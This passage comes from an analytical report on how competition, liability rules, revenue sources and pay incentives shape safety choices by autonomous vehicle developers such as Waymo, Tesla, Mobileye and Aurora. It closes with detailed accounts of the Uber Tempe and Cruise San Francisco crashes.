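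*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why companies race. Each company bears only part of the danger it adds, and each wants to beat the others. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies pass through a critical stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The desire to win accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra risk, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three.

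A backlash against robotaxis would probably be temporary, and a developer with a good record might survive it. The shared risk therefore gives robotaxi developers less reason for restraint than it gives the developers in these models, although the reward for winning is also smaller.

### How liability can make a developer careful

Economic theory gives some reasons to expect developers to be careful. Buyers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and a company that plans to be in business for decades has a reputation to protect. Liability also gives developers a reason to avoid harming people who aren't their customers.

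Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose each car causes $3,000 of expected harm over its life. A $400 sensor would reduce this to $2,000, and adding a $300 software check would reduce it to $1,500. The court requires the sensor but doesn't know the software check exists.

A strictly liable developer adds both the sensor and the check, because each saves more in damages than it costs. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing once it installs the sensor, so it has no legal reason to add the check. Strict liability therefore makes better use of information that only the developer has. But under strict liability the developer still pays $1,500 in damages per car, which raises the price and may reduce sales.

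A negligence rule works best where a court can state in advance what a careful system should do. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) distinguishes driving tasks that engineers can specify in advance, such as stopping at a red light, from those that are easier to judge by their outcome, such as merging. A court could easily set a standard for stopping at red lights, but for merging it might have to rely on the crash record, which may be too short to show much.

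### Crashes between two autonomous cars

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that strict liability may have no effect on safety. In Shavell's model, every vehicle is autonomous and every accident involves two of them. If a crash costs each owner $25,000, the total cost to society is $50,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000. The payments cancel, leaving each owner $25,000 worse off, the same as without liability.

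Making the manufacturers liable doesn't help. They recover the damages by charging owners a fee per mile, and the owners receive compensation for their own losses, so each owner still treats a crash as costing $25,000. If a better sensor costs $30,000 for every crash it prevents, neither owner will pay for it, although each prevented crash would save society $50,000.

Shavell proposes that the damages go to the state instead. Each owner then bears $25,000 in damages, directly or through the manufacturer's fee, plus their own $25,000 loss. The total equals the full cost of the crash, so the sensor becomes worth buying. A drawback is that victims would need their own insurance, because they would receive nothing from the other side.

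A negligence rule does better than ordinary strict liability in this model, because manufacturers meet the required standard to avoid paying damages. Owners still drive too much. Doubling a car's mileage doubles its encounters with other cars, but its owner counts only half the cost of the resulting crashes.

The payments cancel only because each car both causes and suffers harm. A pedestrian doesn't pay damages to a robotaxi company, so under ordinary strict liability the company can have to pay for the pedestrian's entire loss.

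### Liability and the date of launch

Shavell's model does not include a launch date. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) modeled a single company that decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch an autonomous car and what to charge for it. The model assumes that conventional cars are already on sale and that safety builds up gradually through investment. Its numbers are based on the American car market.

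Making the company pay a larger share of crash costs raised the safety it eventually reached. But it also delayed the launch and reduced early sales, which gave the company less reason to invest at the start, so the first cars on the road were less safe than under a more lenient rule. If liability was too strict, the company never developed the car.

An invented example shows why the early and late effects differ. The table gives what a company saves in damages by making a safety improvement:

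| | Early years | Mature market |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | $100 × 150,000 cars = $15 million | $100 × 500,000 cars = $50 million |
| Strict rule | $150 × 60,000 cars = $9 million | $150 × 400,000 cars = $60 million |

If an early improvement costs $10 million, the company makes it only under the lenient rule, whereas it makes a later one costing $55 million only under the strict rule.

In Dawid and Muehlheusser's calculations, the early losses outweighed the later gains. They concluded that strict liability should not make producers of autonomous cars pay more than carmakers already do. A well-designed negligence rule could do better, because it encouraged early investment without reducing long-run safety. Requiring a minimum level of safety before launch had similar effects. Even with weak liability, customers gave the company a strong reason to invest, because people who expect to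 bear the cost of crashes pay less for a dangerous car.

The evidence from other industries that Dawid and Muehlheusser review is mixed. In a 1988 survey, about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to improve a product's safety, and as many said it had kept them from introducing new products. A 1993 study of American manufacturers found that liability increased innovation on average. More recent work found that higher liability for suppliers of medical implants strongly reduced innovation.

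### Sharing the road with human drivers

Autonomous cars will probably share the road with human drivers for decades. Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024) modelled this period in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*. They distinguished four kinds of crash, by whether the vehicle that causes the crash and the vehicle it hits are autonomous or conventional. In the model, a government sets the share of the damage that a single developer must pay for when its autonomous cars cause a crash. The developer then chooses the price and safety of its cars, and consumers choose between autonomous and conventional cars.

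A safer autonomous car causes fewer crashes. It also avoids some that human drivers would have caused, for example by swerving out of the way, which makes conventional cars safer too. Dawid and colleagues call this the "rival externality" because the developer improves a competing product and can't charge that product's buyers for the benefit.

They also assume that, as autonomous cars mature, further improvements mostly help them cope with human mistakes. Suppose an early improvement prevents eight crashes that the developer's cars would have caused and two that human drivers would have. At $50,000 a crash, a developer fully liable for its own cars' mistakes saves $400,000 of the $500,000 benefit. If a later improvement prevents one crash caused by the developer's cars and five caused by human drivers, the developer saves only $50,000 of the $300,000 benefit. Liability for its own cars'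 mistakes may therefore give a developer less and less reason to improve safety, even when large benefits remain.

Liability rules for human drivers also matter. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) considers drivers who can buy an autonomous car to avoid both the effort of driving carefully and the risk of being sued. Suppose a careful driver's effort costs $300 a year and the remaining crashes cost others $200. An autonomous car would cost $320 a year to keep safe and cause $50 of harm. Switching would cut the total cost from $500 to $370.

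Under strict liability for everyone, the driver will pay up to $500 a year for the autonomous car, and the manufacturer makes a profit at any price above $370. Under negligence for everyone, a careful driver owes nothing after a crash and will pay only $300. That is less than the $320 the manufacturer has to spend, so the sale doesn't happen. De Chiara and colleagues concluded that negligence leads to too few autonomous cars and too little research on making them safer. A mixed rule, with strict liability for drivers and negligence for the manufacturer, could encourage even more people to switch.

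Once people own autonomous cars, however, they may use them too much, because the manufacturer pays for the crashes. De Chiara and colleagues suggest making the owner pay a third party, such as the state, when the car causes a crash. Unlike in Shavell's proposal, the manufacturer would still compensate the victim.

### Who sells the insurance

Insurance can also change a developer's incentives. *Safety, Liability, and Insurance Markets in the Age of Automated Driving* (Vignon and Bahrami, 2024) models a carmaker that sells autonomous cars and a second company that runs roadside equipment to help them drive. Either company can insure the customer, and so can a traditional insurer.

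If one company supplies both the cars and the roadside equipment, it insures customers fully and considers the whole cost of accidents. When separate companies supply them, customers are still fully insured, but the carmaker considers only part of that cost. A suitable liability rule can correct this. Traditional insurers aren't necessary when everyone knows in advance what accidents will cost, and they can even reduce safety. They may be useful if the carmaker and the roadside company offer only limited insurance.

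A monopoly does well in this model partly because the people who suffer the losses are its customers. The model has only autonomous cars on the road, so there are no pedestrians whose injuries the company could ignore.

### Why the models disagree

Dawid and Muehlheusser favour a well-designed negligence rule, while De Chiara and colleagues favour strict liability. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, safety takes years to build, so a rule that delays sales also delays investment. De Chiara and colleagues model a single decision to invest, so strict liability cannot cause that delay. They also change the rule for human drivers, so strict liability gives people a reason to buy an autonomous car as well as adding to the manufacturer's costs.

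Three of the liability models, including both by Dawid and co-authors, have only one developer of autonomous cars, so the developer can postpone its launch without losing customers to a rival. In a race, the delay that strict liability causes might be an advantage, because developers would otherwise launch too early. Many of the race models, however, leave out the courts that might punish the winner for a dangerous product.

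Most of the liability results also assume that the developer can pay whatever it owes. This is reasonable for Alphabet, but less so for a start-up. If a start-up can't pay, a stricter rule may have little effect on how it behaves after launch, while putting more pressure on competitors that can pay.

### Early deployment as a safety measure

Some researchers argue that society should accept imperfect autonomous cars because driving on public roads will make them safer. *The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will Make* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) compares this with human training. A new cashier can learn on the job, whereas an airline pilot needs 1,500 hours of flight time first. Both continue to improve with experience, but a pilot's early mistakes do much more harm.

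A developer that launches early gets more data, including examples of rare events, but it puts its customers and its brand at risk. The three economists thought the case for launching early was clear for a feature that suggests email replies, which many users enjoyed even when 70% of the suggestions were useless. They called the case "less clear" for cars. They also noted that people who volunteer to test a self-driving car may enjoy risk more than the average driver, so the system could learn from unrepresentative drivers.

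RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a stronger case for launching early. It presents the results of *The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compared 500 possible futures. Launching early saved more lives in the long run in all of them. The article describes two:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
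| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | nearly perfect |
| Time until autonomous cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. So from 2040, the cars in the two scenarios are about equally safe, and the early launch saves more lives mainly because more people have switched to them. Experience on the road matters because it makes the cars safer sooner. If developers could learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, they could avoid some of the early risk without waiting until 2040.

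The early cars in these figures are already safer than human drivers, so the figures don't support releasing a car that is worse. Templeton's argument after the Uber crash went further, allowing for early cars that killed far more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the robotics company Nuro at the time, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

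A regulator would also find it very hard to tell when a car had become 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, confirming that improvement in the death rate would take about 22 billion miles of driving, or roughly a thousand years for their fleet of 100 cars, so the regulator would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as injuries, near misses and simulations.

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should not be on public roads until it meets minimum safety requirements. Once it does, he thinks the company may reasonably weigh further improvements against profit. He accepts that nobody should wait for perfection. If robotaxis were already 100 times safer than human drivers, it would be hard to justify keeping them off the road until they were 1,000 times safer. But he argues that people too often use the saying "don't let the perfect be the enemy of the good" as an excuse for "cutting inappropriate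 corners on safety". He also criticises companies that respond to persistent failures by saying that they are always improving.

Koopman's requirements go beyond the total number of deaths. A robotaxi service could reduce that total while putting pedestrians at greater risk, including people who can't afford to ride in one. The learning argument can hide this, because the people who bear the early risk may not be the ones who benefit later, and the developer keeps the data. Some of his requirements are also easier to check than a death rate. If robotaxis keep blocking a fire station's driveway, a city will find out long before they have driven 275 million miles.

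## How a developer's source of revenue shapes its safety design

If safety makes money mainly by letting developers remove the human supervisor, their safety methods are likely to depend on what they sell. A company that sells driverless rides has a reason to pay for extra sensors and checks, while one that sells driver assistance can rely on the customer to catch mistakes and has a reason to keep the hardware cheap.

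Waymo and Tesla fit this prediction, but two companies are weak evidence because they also differ in age, funding and engineering beliefs. Mobileye, Aurora and Tesla's robotaxi service help separate the effect of revenue from these other differences.

| | What it sells | Who is responsible for the driving | Who pays for the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless rides | Waymo | Waymo |
| Tesla (private cars) | Cars and supervised software | The person at the wheel | The car buyer |
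| Tesla (robotaxis) | Driverless rides | Tesla | Tesla |
| Mobileye | Driver assistance for carmakers | The person at the wheel | The carmaker, then the car buyer |
| Aurora | Driverless systems for freight | Aurora and its partners | The freight company that buys the truck |

A jury can find a carmaker partly at fault even when a driver was supposed to be supervising.

### Waymo's sensors, maps and checks

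Waymo's cars combine three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three than with any one removed, but he gave no figures.

The cars also carry detailed maps. Waymo describes the map as another input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and frees the computer to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. It also says maps speed up its testing, so it can offer driverless rides in a new area from the first trip. But somebody has to map each area before launch and keep the map up to date.

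Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes three components of its driving software. A fast component merges the sensor data and handles immediate reactions. A slower one, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower component can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A third component predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

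The separate layer that checks these paths works partly because the model produces an explicit list of objects and lanes as well as internal numbers that nobody can interpret. The checker can compare a planned path with a cyclist's listed position. If the list omits the cyclist, the checker may approve a path that would hit them.

Waymo calls this layer independent, but the model that generates the paths also supplies some of the signals used to check them. How much this matters depends on how often the model and the layer fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 trips and the layer misses one such path in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million trips. If a tenth of the model's errors also cause the layer to miss the dangerous path, one gets through about once in a million trips,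 a hundred times as often.

Before Waymo releases new software, it goes through a cycle of testing:

1. Waymo's automated critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better responses to those situations and trains the driving model on them.
3. The new version drives in a simulator where other road users react to it, and the critic checks whether the problem has gone.
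4. Waymo releases the software only if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk. This step includes human experts.

Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot. Waymo's human review and its record on real roads are therefore important checks on the automated evaluation.

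All this is expensive, and a company whose customers supervised the cars would need less of it. The expense makes commercial sense for Waymo, which was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week by August 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*.

### Tesla's cameras and driving styles

Tesla calls its driver assistance software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It relies on cameras, without lidar or radar, and its core is a single network, a design known as "end-to-end". Tesla trains it on data collected by cars that customers have paid for, and those customers also supervise the software without pay.

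Tesla says it uses cameras alone because that is safer. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued on the social network X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention", which occurs when they disagree with the cameras and the software has to choose which to rely on.

This argument is more about software than sensors. In the detector example, a second sensor helped because the software combined the two scores optimally. Software that combines them badly could do worse than a camera-only system. Waymo's record shows that a developer can combine the sensors well enough to run a driverless service, but it doesn't show that a camera-only system couldn't support one.

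Tesla's supporters also argue that a system that learns to drive anywhere using cameras could expand much faster than Waymo's. Electrek saw no clear evidence in August that this was happening.

FSD also lets the driver choose how aggressively the car behaves. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a slow driving style called Sloth and, about a week later, a fast one called Mad Max. According to release notes quoted by Electrek, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than an existing style called Hurry. The software bases its speed on the chosen style, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, according to the notes quoted by The Autopian.

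Some drivers reported that Teslas in Mad Max mode exceeded the speed limit, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. According to Carrier Management (2025), the agency added that the person at the wheel was "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

A faster driving style saves the driver time, but other road users share the added danger. On a 20-mile journey, driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves about 80 seconds and increases the car's kinetic energy by 16%. A company that sells software to drivers has a reason to offer a faster style, though the release of Sloth shows that some customers want a more cautious car.

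### What Tesla pays its chief executive for

Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk in November 2025, with 77% of the votes cast for or against it in favour. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms. Musk can earn up to 423,743,904 shares, about 12% of the company, in 12 equal parts over ten years. For each part, Tesla has to reach a higher market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and one more of these 12 operational milestones:

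- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active FSD subscriptions
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- eight targets for annual profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, starting at $50 billion and ending with $400 billion in each of three separate years

None of them concerns crashes, injuries or any other measure of safety. The subscription target doesn't require driverless operation either, since the agreement defines FSD as a system with "autonomous or similar functionality". A supervised system sold to ten million customers should therefore meet the target.

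The agreement also allows one car to count towards three targets, as a vehicle delivered, an FSD subscription and a robotaxi. This gives the company a reason to use the same hardware in private cars and robotaxis.

Another clause covers events outside Tesla's control, including laws and enforcement policies that restrict FSD or robotaxis. If such an event seriously harms Tesla's ability to meet one of the newer product targets, from September 2028 Musk can earn shares without meeting the required number of operational milestones, provided that Tesla's market value is high enough. In an article that Tesla filed with the securities regulator, board chair Robyn Denholm told critics that "he gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". Musk does have to meet the market value goals, but he can sometimes earn shares without meeting the product goals.

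It is unclear whether the clause would apply if a regulator halted the service because Tesla's own cars were dangerous. The clause covers only events outside the company's control, and the board or one of its committees would decide in good faith whether the halt was such an event.

The award gives Musk some indirect reasons to care about safety. A million robotaxis can't operate "without a human driver in the vehicle", as the agreement requires, if they crash often. Unless he leaves in certain circumstances or the company changes hands, none of the shares are fully his until at least seven and a half years after the award, so a safety scandal before then could cost him a great deal.

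Denholm described the targets as "the goals that the Company has as well" in an interview that Tesla also filed, so they are good evidence of what Tesla's board wants. The targets are weaker evidence that Tesla's managers care less about safety than Waymo's do, because that comparison would need similar details of how Waymo pays its managers.

### Tesla's driverless service and the Cybercab inquiry

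Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human safety monitors on board. In July 2026 it reported 380,000 total unsupervised miles, and by early September the total was one million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this figure may include supervised trips and testing. It also cites an unofficial tracker's count of more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

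Tesla's robotaxi service is growing fast but is still much smaller than Waymo's. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October, but Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Even if all 10 million of Tesla's miles were driverless, they would be far too few to reveal much about the service's death rate.

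On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service. The Cybercab is a two-door car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has manual controls. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how far the certification relies on Tesla's judgment that some standards don't apply to the car.

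*Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla insists the rules on manual controls don't cover the Cybercab. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead obtained a formal exemption. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), an opinion piece very hostile to Musk, quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, calling Tesla's decision to skip that process "gobsmacking".

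The inquiry concerns certification, and NHTSA has not found that the Cybercab is unsafe. Tesla had a commercial reason to avoid the exemption process, though that doesn't mean its reading of the rules is wrong. Federal law has long limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, which would be a serious obstacle for a company aiming for a million robotaxis.

### Mobileye and Aurora

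Mobileye sells mostly to carmakers, which decide whether a better system is worth its price. Its revenue was $492 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 2% from a year earlier (Gasgoo, *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million*, 2026). Mobileye earns more when carmakers choose more capable systems. For example, its advanced driver-assistance contract with Stellantis should bring in more than twice the gross profit per unit of its basic systems (CBINEWS, *Mobileye发布2026财年第二季度财报，上调全年业绩指引，并发布业务概览*, 2026).

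Mobileye also supplies the driving system for robotaxis run by MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, which has begun tests with members of the public in Hamburg, with safety operators on board. These vans have lidar and radar as well as cameras, whereas Mobileye's basic driver assistance can work with a single front camera. Mobileye therefore uses many more sensors when its customer plans to remove the driver.

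Aurora develops driverless systems for heavy trucks. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, and that the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Like Waymo's, Aurora's business depends on removing the driver, but it also depends on the companies that build the trucks.

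In May 2025, a few weeks after Aurora started driverless deliveries in Texas, the truck maker PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora said its trucks were safe without an observer, but it agreed to add one, who did not drive. Paying someone to sit in each truck removes much of the saving from automation, so Aurora had a financial reason to refuse, but it accepted the precaution because it needed PACCAR's cooperation.

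In July 2026, Aurora introduced trucks built with another manufacturer, International. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the trucks' driving hardware costs less than before and should last a million miles. *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026) adds that Roush, the company installing the hardware, aims to equip trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

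### The same sensors in a robotaxi and a private car

Suppose a set of extra sensors costs $10,000. A robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year for five years, a private car drives 12,000 miles a year for 12 years, and a truck's sensors last a million miles, as Aurora intends. All the figures except the truck's mileage are invented.

| | Robotaxi | Truck | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime miles | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 144,000 |
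| Sensor cost per mile | 4 cents | 1 cent | 7 cents |
| What the buyer gains if the sensors make supervision unnecessary | A driver's wages | A driver's wages | The owner's time |
| What the buyer gains if someone still has to supervise | Fewer crashes | Fewer crashes | Fewer crashes |

The private car's cost per mile is less than twice the robotaxi's, so spreading the cost over more miles explains only part of the difference between Waymo and Tesla. The benefits differ much more than the cost per mile does.

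If half the robotaxi's miles are empty, the sensors cost 8 cents per paid mile. On the earlier estimate, a driver's labour costs $6.35 on a five-mile trip, or $1.27 a mile. If the sensors make it possible to remove the driver, they save about 16 times what they cost, before counting the other expenses of a driverless service.

The owner of a private car who still has to supervise the driving benefits from extra sensors only through fewer crashes. At 17 cents a mile, crashes cost about $24,500 over the car's life. If people not directly involved bear three-quarters of that, the owner's share is about $6,100, so even sensors that prevented every crash wouldn't repay their $10,000 price. Counting the owner's pain and lost quality of life would raise the benefit, perhaps by a lot. But the sensors would also raise the price of a $40,000 car to $50,000, and many buyers would choose a cheaper model.

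The result changes if the private car can drive without supervision. At an average of 30 miles per hour, driving 144,000 miles takes 4,800 hours. If the owner values that time at $10 an hour, it is worth $48,000, nearly five times the cost of the sensors. The value of the sensors therefore depends more on whether they remove the need for a supervisor than on who owns the car.

If the sensors cost $1,000 a set, they would need to prevent only about a sixth of crashes for the owner of a supervised car to recover the cost.

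Because Tesla plans to use the same hardware in every vehicle, adding sensors would be expensive. It had delivered just over eight million vehicles by the time of the pay proposal, so it needs about 12 million more to reach the first milestone. Adding a $10,000 set of sensors to each of those would cost about $120 billion. Adding it only to a million robotaxis would cost $10 billion, but data from customers' cars would then be less useful for training the robotaxis, and Tesla could not turn those cars into robotaxis with a software update.

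### Whether revenue is the cause

Mobileye provides the best evidence that a developer's source of revenue affects its safety design, because the same company uses different sensors for different products. The cause may be partly technical, however. A driverless car needs more reliable perception no matter who pays for it, though the way a developer earns money determines whether it attempts driverless operation.

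The history of Waymo's design is harder to explain by revenue. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, long before it sold any rides and before deep learning could extract as much from camera images as it can now. Lidar and detailed maps were a sensible choice on technical grounds alone. Waymo later moved to a few large models because the technology had improved, while what it sold stayed the same.

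Waymo's beliefs about safety may also have shaped its business. In 2013, Google tested a driver assistance system for motorways with its employees. It stopped developing the feature after seeing them nap, put on make-up and use their phones while travelling at speed, and concentrated on cars that didn't need a human to take over.

Tesla's robotaxis provide a more direct test of the revenue theory. Tesla kept its camera-only approach when it moved from supervised software to driverless rides, even in the Cybercab, which has no driver to take over. If revenue determined the design, Tesla should have added sensors, as Mobileye's customer did. Tesla's choice suggests either that engineering belief matters or that its much larger private-car business still determines its robotaxi hardware. The second explanation is consistent with the revenue theory, but it also shows that the theory can easily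 fit either result.

Examples from other companies weaken the evidence for a link between a developer's source of revenue and the type of software it builds. Axios lists Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, alongside Tesla as a developer of end-to-end systems. Aurora has customers similar to Waabi's but takes a less purely end-to-end approach. Zoox and Tesla both run robotaxis without manual controls but dealt with the federal standards in opposite ways.

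Access to money also affects safety design. Alphabet could fund Waymo for more than 15 years while Waymo built maps, sensors and testing systems. A start-up with two years of cash may choose a single camera-based network because it can't afford anything else, regardless of what it plans to sell. Tesla isn't short of money, but it has to sell private cars profitably at a price that millions of people can pay.

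Much of the evidence that Tesla's method is less safe comes from Waymo, its main competitor. In its ten lessons, Waymo never names Tesla, but it rejects relying on cameras alone, pure end-to-end networks and the gradual upgrading of driver assistance, which it calls a "false summit". Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also protect its head start. For example, Waymo's claim that there is no substitute for driverless miles favours Waymo itself, which has by far the most of them.

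Waymo's driving record makes it more credible than most competitors, but the record covers the whole system, so it can't be used to tell how much of the safety comes from lidar, the maps, the validation layer or Waymo's careful choice of where to drive. To separate these, an independent researcher would have to compare versions of the same car with different parts removed, on the same roads. Extra sensors would look much less necessary if Tesla's camera-based cars drove hundreds of millions of driverless miles with a crash rate close to Waymo's.

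## What developers did when safety and service conflicted

A company's sensors and sources of revenue are only indirect evidence of what its staff do when a cautious car annoys passengers or blocks a street. Crash investigations, recall filings and lawsuits are more direct because they record particular decisions. Some of the best-documented decisions were made at Uber, Cruise, Waymo and the robot maker Figure AI, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Federal investigators had data from Uber's car, whereas the evidence about Figure is a former employee's complaint and the company's denial.

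### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, and an operator sat at the wheel to correct its mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how Uber's software handled emergencies.

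Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The second limit was very restrictive, because at that rate the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a step known as action suppression. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

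If the danger remained after the delay and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not record how many of those 25 followed a needless stop.

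Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

The car's sensors picked up Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

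| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
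| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane (the delay begins) |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane (the delay ends and the alarm sounds) |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

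The delay and Uber's limits on braking made the crash more severe, and the recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and could no longer stop in time. If it had braked at once, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If Uber had also let the brakes build up four times as fast, as it did after the crash, the speed would have been in the low 20s.

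The collision was still avoidable. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop, even with the gentle build-up of braking. The main failure was in perception and prediction, because the software could have braked without triggering the delay if it had recognised the danger by then.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software so that it remembered an object's earlier positions. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, resolving the technical obstacles by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased. In its simulation of the crash, the newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

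Uber seems to have reduced misses without adding false alarms, which gives some support to the view that better systems face less of a trade-off between the two. However, the claim comes from Uber, which also changed many things at once. When it resumed road tests, its cars drove only a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

In its final report on the crash, in November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

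Press accounts add a motive that the NTSB's report on the automation does not mention. In 2018 Business Insider, citing internal documents and unnamed employees, reported that managers were preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and wanted the car to jolt its passengers less. This is compatible with the safety motive Uber gave investigators, because false alarms are dangerous in traffic and also spoil a demonstration. The evidence for the demonstration motive is weaker, however, because it depends on sources the public can't identify, whereas Uber itself stated the safety motive to a federal agency.

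### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The crash that led to Cruise's collapse happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise was under pressure from its own expansion and from city officials. In August, California had allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and it was expanding to other cities. Officials were complaining about stalled robotaxis that blocked streets and fire engines. A car that stays in its lane after every minor bump adds to that problem, so there are both service and safety reasons to pull over.

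Cruise's software chose whether to stay still or pull over based on the type of collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so chose to pull over. One camera had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. These findings are good evidence of a technical failure but weak evidence that Cruise put service before safety, because leaving a traffic lane is usually safer than stopping in it.

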